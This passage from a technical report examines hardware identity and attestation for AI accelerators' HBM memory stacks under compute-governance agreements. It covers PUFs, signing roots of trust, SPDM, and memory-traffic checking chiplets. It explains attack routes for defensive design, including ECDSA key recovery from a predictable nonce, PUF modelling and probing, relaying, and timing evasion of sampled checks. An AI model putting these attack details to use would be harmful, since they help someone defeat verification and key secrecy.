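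Even a perfect match does not protect against replay, since a host can add random errors to a recorded pattern and send it again. Direct matching would be most useful where the inspector controls the host, for example when examining a seized accelerator. For remote checks, the stack needs a secret key.

### SRAM in the base die

A logic base die is well suited to an SRAM PUF, since foundries offer SRAM on all their logic processes. The measured chips were made on processes close to those of some HBM4 base dies. TSMC's 12-nanometre process, which SK hynix reportedly uses for its base die, is a refinement of TSMC's 16-nanometre process. Samsung's 4-nanometre base die and TSMC's planned 3-nanometre dies use processes further from those measured, so their makers would have to test the PUF again.

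The SRAM would take up very little room. Synopsys, which now sells SRAM PUFs, says that 0.2 kilobytes, or about 1,600 cells, are enough to identify a chiplet (a small die that shares a package with others). A key would also need a decoder, and the signing logic would probably take up more space than either. Synopsys says its PUF works with any foundry and process, but that is a vendor's claim, and an HBM base die would expose the PUF to unusually high temperatures.

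An SRAM PUF is inconvenient for inspections because the base die can read its start-up pattern only after a loss of power, whereas a host can read DEVICE_ID during a training run. The base die could derive the key at each start and keep it in protected memory until the stack shuts down. Alternatively, the maker could give the PUF its own block of SRAM with a separate power switch, so the base die could restart it without affecting the data in the DRAM.

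Designers can also use circuits made for the purpose. *13fJ/bit probing-resilient 250K PUF array with soft darkbit masking* (Satpathy, Mathew and colleagues, 2014) describes an Intel PUF on a 22-nanometre process with tri-gate transistors, Intel's name for its FinFETs. The chip finds its unstable bits and masks them, or leaves them out of the result, which reduced the error rate to 1.94 percent. Masking leaves fewer errors for the error-correcting code to correct, but the memory maker has to add and test a new circuit, whereas ordinary SRAM already comes with the process.

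### DRAM patterns in the core dies

The core dies also vary from one to the next. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor, and the charge leaks unless the chip refreshes it. An identity derived from these cells would belong to the memory itself, not only to the base die under it. It would need no new circuits, so it might work on stacks already in data centres.

Yüksel, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Centric Computing*, compare several ways to obtain a pattern from DRAM:

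- **Start-up values.** The cells take on characteristic values when the power comes on. Every reading needs a power cycle, as with SRAM.
- **Retention.** The host stops refreshing some cells and waits to see which of them lose their data. This takes minutes at typical operating temperatures.
- **Latency.** The host reads the memory faster than its maker allows. Some cells then fail every time and others never do, and these form the pattern.

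The latency method is the most practical of these. In a test of 223 LPDDR4 chips (low-power DRAM) from all three major makers, it produced a pattern in 88.2 milliseconds whatever the temperature. Another method disturbs cells by repeatedly accessing the rows next to them. *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* (2017) reports that this worked on ordinary devices and remained stable at different ambient temperatures. However, newer DRAM has defences against such disturbance, which could weaken the pattern.

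*In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (Başer, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which opens several rows of DRAM at once. Half of the rows are filled with ones and half with zeros, so that their charges nearly cancel out and small differences in the silicon determine how the chip reads each column. The team repeated this 100 times for each group of rows on 112 DDR4 chips, the kind of DRAM used in ordinary computers.

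They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. Repeated readings of the same device had average indices of 89.0 to 94.9 percent, depending on how many rows they opened. Readings from different devices had indices of 2.4 to 4.0 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with the SRAM results, which are Hamming distances. If two sets are equally large, an index of 89 percent means that about 6 percent of each set is missing from the other.

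Heat made the patterns less repeatable. The team took references at 50 °C and then tested one module at 55, 60, 70 and 85 °C. The lowest index for each design fell with each increase in temperature. The team recommends enrolling each device at several temperatures. They also found that row groups in the same section of a chip gave correlated patterns, so they used only one group from each section.

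The method worked on every SK hynix chip tested but on none from Samsung or Micron. An agreement could hardly rely on a PUF that works on chips from only one of the three HBM makers. The latency method worked on chips from all three, at least in LPDDR4.

None of these experiments used HBM, and there appears to be no published measurement of a PUF in an HBM stack. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes power measurements of 36 HBM2 stacks on programmable boards, made with a version of DRAM Bender, the test platform that Başer and colleagues also used. The stacks were probably Samsung's, so the multiple-row method might well fail on them, but researchers could try the latency method with the same kind of test bench.

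Using a DRAM PUF in an accelerator would raise further problems. The accelerator's memory controller normally follows the timing rules that most DRAM PUFs break, so its designer would have to allow exceptions. The test would overwrite or risk corrupting data in the rows it used. Error correction inside newer stacks could hide some of the failures that form the pattern. The most serious problem is that the host would issue the commands and receive the raw responses, so it could record and replay them.

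Custom base dies could remove the last of these difficulties. In NVIDIA's NVHBM, the base die contains the memory controller, so it could run the test on the core dies itself without exposing the result to the host. It could then combine the DRAM pattern with one from its own SRAM, so a change to either part would alter the key. For the standard HBM4 base die, SRAM alone is the simpler choice because the die is already very hard to separate from the DRAM above it.

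### Heat under the stack

The heat sink sits on top of the stack, far from the base die. Elahi, Elshamy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*, explain that heat spreads easily within a die but poorly from one die to the next. Layers far from the heat sink, usually those next to the base die, therefore collect excess heat. Their model contains no temperatures in degrees, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how hot an SRAM PUF would become.

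A PUF's reliability depends on how much the temperature has changed since enrolment. Zeinzinger and colleagues enrolled two types of microcontroller from the same product family at 25 °C. At 50 °C, the average error rate rose from 3.9 to 5.4 percent in one type and from 4.2 to 7.7 percent in the other. In the worst reading, 11.4 percent of the bits were wrong. Closely related chips can thus differ considerably, which is one reason to test each base die separately.

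FinFET SRAM seems less sensitive. Masoumian and colleagues found that temperatures up to 85 °C had little effect, probably because higher temperatures increase both electrical noise and the mismatch within each cell, and these two effects nearly cancel. If the error rate reached their maximum of 14 percent, the bound on the probability of a false rejection in the worked example would rise from 10⁻⁴¹ to about 10⁻¹⁹, still assuming independent bits.

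The published FinFET results stop at 85 °C, and a busy base die may get hotter. Purpose-made circuits have been tested over a wider range. *A 553F2 2 Transistor Amplifier Based Physically Unclonable Function* (2018) reports tests from −40 to 120 °C in which as few as 0.2 percent more bits flipped per 10 °C, or about 2 percent between 25 and 120 °C. An SRAM PUF may also avoid the highest temperatures because it produces its pattern at start-up, before a new workload has heated the stack, although the stack would still be hot after a quick restart.

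### Ageing

A transistor that stays switched on slowly becomes harder to turn on. In an SRAM cell that keeps its start-up value, this ageing weakens the side that determined the value, so the two sides become more equal and the start-up value less predictable. Wang and colleagues found only a small effect after two years at room temperature. The average within-device distance rose from 2.49 to 2.97 percent, and the between-device distance hardly changed.

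Newer transistors at higher temperatures did much worse. In *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025) kept SRAM on two 14-nanometre boards at 75 °C for 18 weeks. At the start, 4 to 6 percent of the bits differed from the first reading, and by the end just under 13 percent did. They equate this period with about half a year of normal use, but 75 °C may be normal for a base die under a busy HBM stack.

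How much the error rate would rise over an accelerator's life is uncertain. Masoumian and colleagues calculate that it rises by 1 to 1.2 percentage points a month and extrapolate this to at least 36 points over three years. An old chip would then differ from its own reference almost as much as from another chip, and no practical code could recover the key. This straight-line estimate is probably too pessimistic, because 17.5 percent of the cells need correction in the same paper's simulation, which covers about three years. Wang and colleagues also found that errors increased faster at the beginning of their test than after the first year.

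As a simple countermeasure to ageing, the chip can write the opposite value into every cell after reading the pattern. Ageing then weakens the side of the cell that loses at start-up, which makes the original start-up value more likely. In the same 14-nanometre test, the distance fell over time on all four memories with this method, instead of rising. The simulated share of cells that needed correction dropped from 17.5 to 4.5 percent. Writing the opposite values also erases the secret pattern from the SRAM, which is necessary anyway. The base die would have to reserve these cells for the PUF, but so few cells take up almost no space.

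### Modelling, probing and leaks

Strong PUFs are vulnerable to modelling attacks, in which an attacker records some challenges and responses and trains a machine-learning model to predict the rest. A basic arbiter PUF is easy to model because its total delay is roughly the sum of the delays at each switch. The model needs to estimate only about as many numbers as there are switches, even though the number of possible challenges is enormous. The host of an HBM stack would be well placed for this attack, since it carries every challenge and response. Designers have proposed circuits that are harder to model, and attackers have in turn improved their models.

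Sisinni and colleagues consider such attacks less effective against weak PUFs, which have few responses and usually keep them inside the chip. This favours an SRAM or ring oscillator PUF over an arbiter PUF for the base die. A weak PUF therefore also requires cryptographic logic in the stack, because its key is useful in a remote check only if the stack can sign with it.

Weak PUFs are vulnerable to physical attacks. In laboratory work on older microcontrollers, skilled attackers have read SRAM start-up values from opened chips and altered a second chip to imitate the first. "Unclonable" is therefore too strong a word. The factory cannot make two chips with the same pattern, but someone with expensive equipment may be able to modify one chip later to match another. Attackers can also measure the chip's power use or radiation while it uses the key. Verbauwhede (2021), in *Hardware Security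 Knowledge Area*, points out that seals and similar evidence of tampering do not reveal such measurements, because the chip is operating normally.

An operator who wants to cheat gains more from stealing the key than from cloning the pattern. With the key, an ordinary computer can sign in place of the stack, even though nobody can copy the silicon. An attacker who can change the helper data and observe when key recovery fails may also learn parts of the pattern.

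Defences exist against each of these attacks. Coatings and dense layers of metal make a chip harder to probe, and sensors can detect an attempt to open it. Careful circuit design reduces the information the chip leaks through its power use. A check on the helper data lets the chip reject altered versions, and the chip can erase the key after each use. The structure of an HBM package also helps, since an attacker must get past the core dies or the interposer without destroying the base die.

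A state could practise on spare stacks and would eventually have a good chance of breaking one. But an operator who wanted to hide 100 accelerators would have to extract a different key from each of 800 stacks. This would take less work if the attackers found a leak that they could measure without opening the package. Their chance of finding one depends mainly on the quality of the base-die design, which only independent laboratories with real samples could test.

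### What a PUF adds to a key in fuses

The conventional alternative is to store a secret key in fuses, small elements in the chip that the maker can set only once. This is simpler because the key reads correctly every time, regardless of temperature, and needs no helper data. HBM stacks already contain permanent storage for serial numbers and repairs, so the usual argument for a PUF, that it saves the cost of such storage, is weak here.

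An advantage of a PUF is that its key does not exist while the chip is off. An attacker can examine a chip's fuses under a microscope without powering it, but can get a PUF's key only while the chip is running. The stored helper data alone does not reveal the key, provided the PUF's pattern is random enough.

A PUF can also prevent the maker from knowing the key, but so can fuses. Lebedev and colleagues describe a chip that generates and stores a random key internally, so that only the public half leaves the silicon. However, a factory that writes keys into fuses can give two chips the same key, which it cannot do with an honestly built PUF because nobody chooses the pattern. This would protect an agreement against a factory employee who copies keys and against a stolen key list.

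An identity derived from a physical unclonable function (PUF) would not protect against a manufacturer that cheats in the design. Lebedev and colleagues assume an honest manufacturer that might be curious about the keys but builds the circuit correctly. A dishonest one could replace the PUF with a fixed number, and the outputs would look just as random to an inspector. Only examining the chip's design and opened samples could reveal the substitution.

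## Adding logic that signs proof of identity

The base die also needs circuits that calculate signatures and keep the stack's secret key away from the host, whether that key comes from a PUF or from fuses. The key and these circuits form a root of trust, the small part of a chip that all its other proofs depend on. Many data-centre processors already contain a root of trust, but no memory maker appears to have announced one for an HBM stack.

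### The circuits a base die would need

The developers of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, presented its main parts at Hot Chips (2023). They include fuses, read-only memory, a small processor, cryptographic engines, a random number generator and working memory. A base die would need much the same:

- a device key, or a secret from which the die derives the key at each start;
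- a random number generator, which supplies numbers that nobody can guess;
- a signature engine, which does the arithmetic on very large numbers;
- a small controller, which receives the challenge and returns the answer;
- protected firmware, the controller's program, which the operator must not be able to replace.

A poor random number generator can reveal the key. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme that uses elliptic curves, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The chip picks a random number k, derives r from it and calculates:

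s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

Here h is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the message, d is the secret key and n is a fixed public number. Everyone can know r, s and h. Anyone who also knows k can rearrange the formula to get the key:

d = (s·k − h) / r mod n

A single predictable k is enough to reveal the key. Some versions of the scheme calculate k from the key and the message, which removes this danger. A chip without a PUF would still need good random numbers when it first generates its key.

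The firmware is hard to store because recent logic processes often lack the flash memory that would normally hold it. For this reason, the second generation of OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, replaces flash and fuses with a newer kind of memory. A base die could instead keep its whole program in read-only memory, which would prevent both tampering and bug fixes. Or the host could supply the program at each start, and a small loader in the die would check the maker's signature before running it. The maker could then fix bugs, but anyone who controlled its signing key could also change what the stack signs.

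Area should be a minor problem. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on modern processes, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group that maintains it. SK hynix's HBM4 stack has a footprint of about 141 square millimetres, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If the base die fills this footprint, Caliptra would take up roughly 0.2 percent of it. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (Ciani, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of OpenTitan designed for use inside a larger chip. It takes up 1.7 square millimetres on a 22-nanometre process, which would be 1.2 percent of the base die, and it would be smaller on a 12- or 4-nanometre process.

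The Caliptra figure may be too low for a current version. CHIPS Alliance does not name the manufacturing process, and Caliptra 2.0 added a larger subsystem around the original core. In *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), Bryankel of Microsoft gives 1,640,145 logic gates for the complete subsystem, about 62 percent of them for cryptographic engines and key handling. This count probably leaves out the main memories. According to the CHIPS Alliance hardware specification, those for the processor core alone include 512 kilobytes of RAM. But even a block of 2 square millimetres would occupy only 1.4 percent of the base die, and a stack that only signs challenges could omit Caliptra's functions for recovering damaged firmware.

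The standard base die seems to have room for logic that signs proof of identity. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that most of this die is passive routing and that the core dies above largely determine its size. Samsung's plans for the spare area include sensors, self-test circuits, memory repair and computing, but the report mentions no security function.

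CHIPS Alliance forecasts that Caliptra will use "mere Joules per year", since the block is idle after start-up except when other circuits use it. As a rough check, a signing block that drew 0.1 watts for one second a day would use 36.5 joules a year. The host's interface to one HBM4E stack draws 9 watts, according to figures from the chip-design company GUC that Tom's Hardware reported, so it uses that much energy in about four seconds. An idle block also leaks current, so the designer should switch off its power between checks.

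### One exchange, from challenge to check

Suppose an inspector wants to check a stack from SK hynix. The inspector's computer already holds the company's root public key, which SK hynix handed over directly. The exchange would then run as follows:

1. The inspector's computer generates a random challenge of 32 bytes and sends it to the host.
2. The host passes the challenge to the base die.
3. The controller in the base die joins the challenge to the stack's serial number and a record of its firmware, then calculates a hash of the whole message.
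4. The signature engine signs the hash with the device key, which stays inside the die.
5. The host reads the message and signature and sends them to the inspector, along with the stack's certificates.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. In this example, SK hynix has used its root key to sign a certificate for the plant that finished the stack, and the plant has used its own key to sign one for the stack. SK hynix can therefore keep its root key locked away while the plant routinely signs certificates.

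The inspector's computer works down this chain, checking the plant's certificate with the root key, the stack's certificate with the plant's key, and the answer with the stack's key. It then confirms that the message contains the challenge it just sent, and that the registry lists the stack and has not withdrawn its certificate. Lebedev and colleagues describe a similar order for checking a processor, which ends by comparing the reported software with a known good version.

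The fresh challenge prevents replay because an old signature covers an old challenge. If an operator had recorded the signatures for a trillion earlier challenges, the chance that the next random 256-bit challenge matched one of them would be 10¹²/2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁶⁵. The inspector must make the challenges unpredictable, because an operator who could guess next month's challenges could collect the signatures now and then move the stack.

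The host cannot forge an answer because it does not have the device key. If the host changes the challenge, the serial number or any other part of the message, the signature no longer matches. The host can only deliver the answer, withhold it or get one from somewhere else.

### Blocking and relaying

An operator can block a check by having the host drop the challenge or by claiming that the test port has failed. When no answer arrives, the inspector cannot tell a fault from a refusal. At a site with 80,000 stacks, a genuine fault rate of 0.1 percent would leave 80 stacks unresponsive. The agreement would need a rule for unresponsive stacks, such as inspecting the accelerator in person, and a limit on how many a site may have.

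Relaying is harder to notice. If the stacks can sign, the operator in the earlier example, who secretly sells 100 accelerators, can't just program a computer to return their 800 serial numbers. The computer must forward every challenge to the buyer's accelerators and wait for their answers. The genuine signatures prove that the right stacks exist, have power and can be reached through the host, but not where they are.

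This still makes the fraud harder, because the buyer must keep the accelerators connected to the seller for as long as inspections continue. One outage would cut off all 800 stacks at once. The requirement would deter a smuggler who wants no further contact with the buyer, but it would do little to deter a government that moved its own accelerators to a secret site.

Response time can reveal some relays. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so sending a challenge to a stack 1,000 kilometres away and returning the answer adds at least 10 milliseconds. An inspector with a trusted device beside the host could notice this delay if the stack always took the same time to sign. A site 20 kilometres away would add only 0.2 milliseconds, which normal variation in the host's software could hide. The inspector would need separate evidence that the stack is in the package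 under inspection.

### What DICE and SPDM provide

The designers of a signing base die would not have to invent its cryptography. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a method from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, for tying a device's keys to the firmware it runs. As Sisinni and colleagues explain, the device starts with a unique secret and calculates a second one from it:

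CDI = HMAC(UDS, Hash(firmware))

UDS stands for unique device secret, and HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret. The result, called the compound device identifier (CDI), supplies the keys for the first layer of firmware. That layer repeats the calculation for the next one.

If an operator loads altered firmware that signs anything it receives, the hash changes, which changes the CDI and the keys, so the altered firmware cannot produce the approved version's keys. Legitimate updates also change the keys, so Caliptra keeps a permanent identity key separate from its firmware keys. An inspector can then recognise the same stack after an update and see which firmware version is running. A base die with its whole program in read-only memory would have no firmware updates and could use the permanent key alone.

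The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardises the messages between the device and whoever checks it. The industry standards body DMTF published version 1.4 in May 2025 in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), and SPDM became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). Commercial devices already use it. NVIDIA (2025) lists the commands it supports for device attestation, including GET_CERTIFICATE for the certificate chain, CHALLENGE for proof of the key and GET_MEASUREMENTS for a report on the firmware. Other commands first let the two sides agree on a version and a signature scheme.

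HBM has no standard way to carry these messages. SPDM needs a separate specification, called a binding, for each kind of connection. *Updates On SPDM Specifications* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) lists bindings for MCTP (a protocol for managing server components), TCP (the usual internet transport) and storage drives, but none for DRAM or HBM. DMTF (2025) also does not name JEDEC among the partners in its announcement of SPDM's support for new signature schemes. Someone, most plausibly JEDEC, would have to define an HBM command that delivers a challenge, another that reads the answer, and a signal that the answer is ready. The port's spare instruction codes would let each maker add its own commands, but accelerator designers would then have to support three versions.

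The accelerator could also handle SPDM and leave only the signing to the base die, which would keep the die simple. Caliptra already offers a signing service like this to software elsewhere on its chip. The base die must not sign arbitrary text from the host, though, because an operator could then write a false report about the stack and get a genuine signature for it. The die should always add its own serial number and firmware record to the message it signs.

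Memory makers have already begun related work. In a conference presentation on SPDM, Gupta (2025) said that Micron was working towards secure boot and attestation in its memory and storage products. Samsung worked with Microsoft, Google and others on the key management for storage drives in Caliptra 2.1. CHIPS Alliance lists DIMMs, the memory modules used in ordinary servers, among the devices that Caliptra 2.0 should eventually cover.

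### Three routes to the signing logic

The IEEE 1500 test port is the simplest route. At the top clock speed in the 2015 standard, it carries 50 megabits per second. The time to read a signature follows from its length. An ML-DSA-65 signature, for example, has 3,309 bytes:

3,309 × 8 / 50,000,000 = 0.00053 seconds

ML-DSA is a newer scheme that should resist quantum computers, and 65 denotes the middle of its three sizes.

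| Data | Size in bytes | Time at 50 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 32 | 5 microseconds |
| Elliptic-curve signature, 256-bit | 64 | 10 microseconds |
| Elliptic-curve signature, 384-bit (NVIDIA's choice) | 96 | 15 microseconds |
| ML-DSA-65 signature | 3,309 | 0.53 milliseconds |
| Two ML-DSA-65 certificates | about 11,000 | 1.8 milliseconds |

The registry could store the certificates, so the stack would not have to supply them. HBM4's port may run at a different speed, but even a port a thousand times slower would deliver the ML-DSA signature in about half a second.

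Calculating the signature probably takes longer than reading it. CHIPS Alliance says that Caliptra starts up and generates its whole chain of DICE keys and certificates in less than 200 milliseconds at 400 megahertz. Even if one signature took that long, an accelerator could check its eight stacks one after another in about 1.6 seconds. All the accelerators in a data centre could do this at the same time, so the port is not the obstacle.

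The choice of signature scheme matters more because nobody can replace the signature engine after manufacture. A large quantum computer could derive an elliptic-curve private key from the public key and then sign in place of the stack. It could not undermine past inspections, since their challenges would have expired. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Elliptic curves may well remain secure that long. But SPDM 1.4 and Caliptra 2.1 already support ML-DSA, and its longer signature adds only half a millisecond, so new base dies should probably include it.

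The ordinary memory interface is about 330,000 times faster than the test port, though signing doesn't need that speed. To use this interface, designers could reserve one memory address as a mailbox, where the host would write the challenge and later read the signature. The base die would have to pick these requests out of the normal traffic, which it mostly just routes onwards, and the extra logic could slow every read. The host also expects data after a fixed number of clock cycles, so it would have to keep checking the mailbox until the signature was ready.

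A custom base die is a better option than the test port, because its controller already interprets requests from the host. If the link between the two chips followed UCIe, an open standard for connecting chiplets, it could carry the exchange as management traffic. UCIe 2.0 describes a transport for such messages, and DMTF and the UCIe Consortium plan to define how MCTP runs over it, according to a DMTF work register. SPDM already runs over MCTP, so a stack with this link would need little that is specific to HBM. However, custom HBM links need not follow UCIe, and a company that controls both ends can choose a private protocol. Standard HBM4 and HBM4E stacks would still have to use the test port.

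### The patent application on memory attestation

US patent application 2023/0119361, *Attestation Logic on Memory for Memory Die Verification*, describes a memory chip that can prove its identity. The maker stores an identifier in one-time fuses. Logic on the chip uses this identifier to generate a public and a private key, for instance with DICE, and sends the public key to the host in a certificate template. The host signs a registration certificate and records it in a registry. When the chip next powers up, the host checks the certificate. If the check fails, the logic can cut off access to the memory.

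The first claim covers any system in which a memory die stores an identifier in programmable circuitry and a host uses that identifier to attest the die. Other claims place the attestation logic on the same die as the memory cells and give every die its own keys. An HBM stack might not need all of this, since its core dies are already hard to separate from the base die.

An agreement could not adopt this scheme without changes, because the host signs the registration certificate, and in an inspection the host belongs to the party under suspicion. The memory maker or another outside body should sign it instead. The application also suggests using the pattern of blown fuses as the identifier, because a chip with 60,000 fuses has 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. That number overstates the security, since makers leave many fuses untouched and set others the same way on every chip. A host may also be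 able to read the repair data, and anyone who learned the pattern could calculate the private key. It would be much safer to store a random secret in fuses that only the signing logic could read.

IPIQ's online copy of the application does not list the inventors or owner, so it is uncertain who filed it. No DRAM or HBM product appears to use the design. The closest commercial example is Micron's Authenta, which adds similar security functions to flash memory. StorageNewsletter's *IoT Security* reports that the Swiss company Swissbit planned to use Authenta in a microSD card. Micron could plausibly have filed the application, but Authenta is not evidence that it did.

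### Extra keys and hidden weaknesses

A valid signature is only as trustworthy as the company that issued the certificate. A memory maker, perhaps under orders from its government, could create a key on an ordinary computer and sign a certificate linking that key to a real stack's serial number. The computer could then respond to identity checks as that stack while the real one is used elsewhere. An issuer could also use such a key to make an honest country's stack seem to respond from a forbidden site. A registry that recorded each stack's public key at the factory would expose a key substituted later, but not a false key that the maker enrolled from the start.

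The designer could also hide a weakness in the chip. If the designer could predict the random number generator's values of k, they could calculate the device key from one signature with the formula above, and the signatures would still pass every test. Alternatively, the designer could add a secret test command that reveals the key. CHIPS Alliance lists the falsification of device secrets by a malicious manufacturer among the threats to Caliptra. It proposes hiding the secrets with a further key in the circuit design, but its specification does not cover factory security.

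Publishing the design of the signing block would let suspicious governments search it for weaknesses. Such a search has worked on OpenTitan, where researchers found a flaw in the controller for permanent memory and wrote a correction that the project accepted, according to Ciani and colleagues. Bryankel says that outside firms check Caliptra with mathematical proofs and that its developers publish their test results. However, Caliptra's specification excludes analogue circuits and the foundry's own components, which can include the physical source of random numbers. Four American companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) also decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Anyone may inspect and use the design, but a rival government might also want to help choose which version goes into the stacks.

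A joint key ceremony would prevent any one company from controlling the issuing key. Representatives of several governments would meet to create the key in shares, so that, for example, any three of five had to cooperate to sign a certificate. They could approve certificates in daily batches and require the same shared approval for firmware updates, as Petrie and Aarne propose for updates to their verification hardware. SPDM 1.4 allows up to eight certificate slots for each signature scheme, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), so a stack could carry one certificate from its maker and another from the agreement's own authority. But the representatives would see only a list of public keys and couldn't tell whether a key came from a chip or a computer. Someone would have to watch the production line where the stacks first report their keys.

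Petrie and Aarne also suggest comparing an open design with scans of randomly chosen chips. A foundry prints its dies from masks, so a hidden circuit in the masks would appear in every die made from them, and a few samples could be enough to find it. If the foundry used altered masks for only 1 percent of dies, a random sample of 300 would have a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, of including at least one altered die. But if only 800 stacks in 100 million were altered, a sample of the same size would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including one.

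Even inspecting a sampled die may not reveal the change. Imaging a 4-nanometre chip layer by layer destroys it and requires equipment that few laboratories have. A foundry can also weaken a transistor without changing the visible wiring, by altering its doping, the impurities that control how it conducts. Scanning a chip also cannot show whether someone has issued an extra key to a computer elsewhere.

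Splitting the work among companies would make fraud harder. When TSMC makes the base die and SK hynix issues the certificates, TSMC does not need to hold the issuing key and SK hynix does not control how the circuit is made. An inspector could also demand a second signature from the accelerator, whose designer has its own issuing key. To forge both signatures, a cheat would need help from a memory maker in South Korea and an accelerator designer in the United States, or have to break two different chips. Countries outside that alliance may still suspect that the two governments would cooperate.

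## Observing memory traffic from beneath the stack

A signature can show which stack produced it, but not what the stack's accelerator is computing. An agreement might limit the computation itself, for example by capping the size of training runs. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, a poster for a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance, James Petrie proposes placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" underneath an accelerator's HBM stacks. The chiplet would observe the data passing between memory and processor and sign statements about the computation.

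Petrie argues that a chiplet in this position would have direct access to the memory and would be physically hard to tamper with. Relying on its evidence would not require trusting the accelerator's main chip. Because leading accelerators share the HBM standard, one design could serve several of them.

The claim about tampering is plausible. All of the stack's data pass through thousands of microbumps on its underside, so an attacker who wanted to bypass the chiplet would have to reroute these connections inside a finished package. Compatibility is harder to achieve because the HBM standard defines how bits travel but not what they represent, and accelerators arrange their data differently. The circuits could be the same everywhere, but the software that interprets the traffic would probably need a version for each family of accelerators.

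### What the chiplet could record

Petrie's examples of evidence include memory snapshots and GPU instructions. A snapshot is a copy of everything in the memory at one moment. During training, this includes the model's weights, the numbers it has learned so far. The chiplet could keep the copy private and sign only a hash of it. Inspectors could later use the signed hash to confirm that data shown to them by the operator had been in the memory at the stated time.

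Taking a snapshot is slow, however. A chiplet that reads 20 gigabytes per second needs 3.2 seconds for a 64-gigabyte stack, and a running workload would overwrite parts of the memory in the meantime. The host would have to pause, or the chiplet would have to read much faster.

Inspectors can tell from the instructions which programs the processor loaded. But Petrie and Aarne point out that this evidence is useful only if inspectors trust the accelerator to execute those instructions. Otherwise, the chip could load the declared program and run a different one. The chiplet must therefore also check results if it is to avoid relying on the main chip, as Petrie promises.

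Data transfers show how accelerators work together. In a large training run, each accelerator on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. Comparing records from the memories of different accelerators could reveal that the accelerators are all part of the same run.

### Repeating small parts of the work

The operator would declare a workload, including the program, the model and the training data. The chiplet would then choose a small calculation at random, record its inputs and output, repeat it and compare the results.

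Suppose the operator declares that the accelerator multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. The full product takes 8,192³, or about 550 billion, multiplications. But each number in the result depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. To check one number, the chiplet needs 16,384 inputs and 8,192 multiplications, about one 67-millionth of the multiplications in the full product.

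This check would almost certainly miss a single wrong number among the 67 million in the result. But if the operator had secretly run a different model, nearly every number would differ from the declared calculation, and one check would usually detect this. The chiplet could not require an exact match, because processors round their results and the rounding depends on the order they add the numbers in.

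Petrie and Aarne would like a checker that can repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator, which has about 0.5 percent of the accelerator's computing power.

A chiplet under one stack may not receive all the numbers it needs. According to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, an unofficial set of presentations, GPUs spread memory addresses across many channels. A single matrix could therefore be distributed over all eight stacks, and the chiplets would have to exchange data. In today's packages, the path between stacks runs through the host, so the chiplets would have to protect their messages against changes.

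### What a one-percent sample would catch

At the standard speed, an HBM4 stack transfers 2 terabytes per second. A checker that handles 20 gigabytes per second could examine this share of the traffic:

20 GB/s ÷ 2,000 GB/s = 0.01 = 1 percent

At 3.3 terabytes per second, the highest speed that Siemens lists for HBM4, the share falls to 0.6 percent.

If the checker has a 1 percent chance of noticing any one violation, it has a 99 percent chance of missing it. For k independent violations, the probability of noticing at least one is:

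P = 1 − (0.99)^k

| Violations (k) | Probability of noticing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

One second of undeclared work at full speed moves 2 terabytes, or two million pieces of one megabyte each. If the checker sampled each piece independently, it would almost certainly pick some of them.

Independence means that missing one violation does not change the chance of missing the next, so the checker has to decide at random, separately for each piece, whether to record it. If it instead records one continuous period of 36 seconds in every hour, it still covers 1 percent of the traffic. But an operator who does all the undeclared work within one second of that hour then has only about a 1 percent chance of being caught, even though that second contains two million violations.

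Choosing each piece of data separately would make it almost impossible to repeat a calculation. If each piece has a 1% chance of being recorded, the chance of recording both inputs and the output of a two-input calculation is 0.01³, or one in a million. The checker should therefore choose whole calculations at random and record all their data.

The operator must also not be able to find out which calculations the checker has chosen. Petrie and Aarne address a similar problem in a protocol that authenticates a random fraction of network traffic. They suggest keeping the cryptographic hardware running all the time, so that its activity does not reveal when a check is under way. The receiving device also makes its own random choice of what to check, so that attackers cannot use a spare device to learn which changes go unnoticed. A guarantee chiplet would need similar precautions.

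The formula also assumes that the checker detects every violation it samples. If it detected only one in ten, the probability of detecting at least one of 100 violations would fall from 63 to 9.5 percent.

### Where the chiplet fits among other designs

Petrie and Aarne's broader proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), combines a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure. The processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and the enclosure protects both from tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, suggests developing the processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open-source roots of trust.

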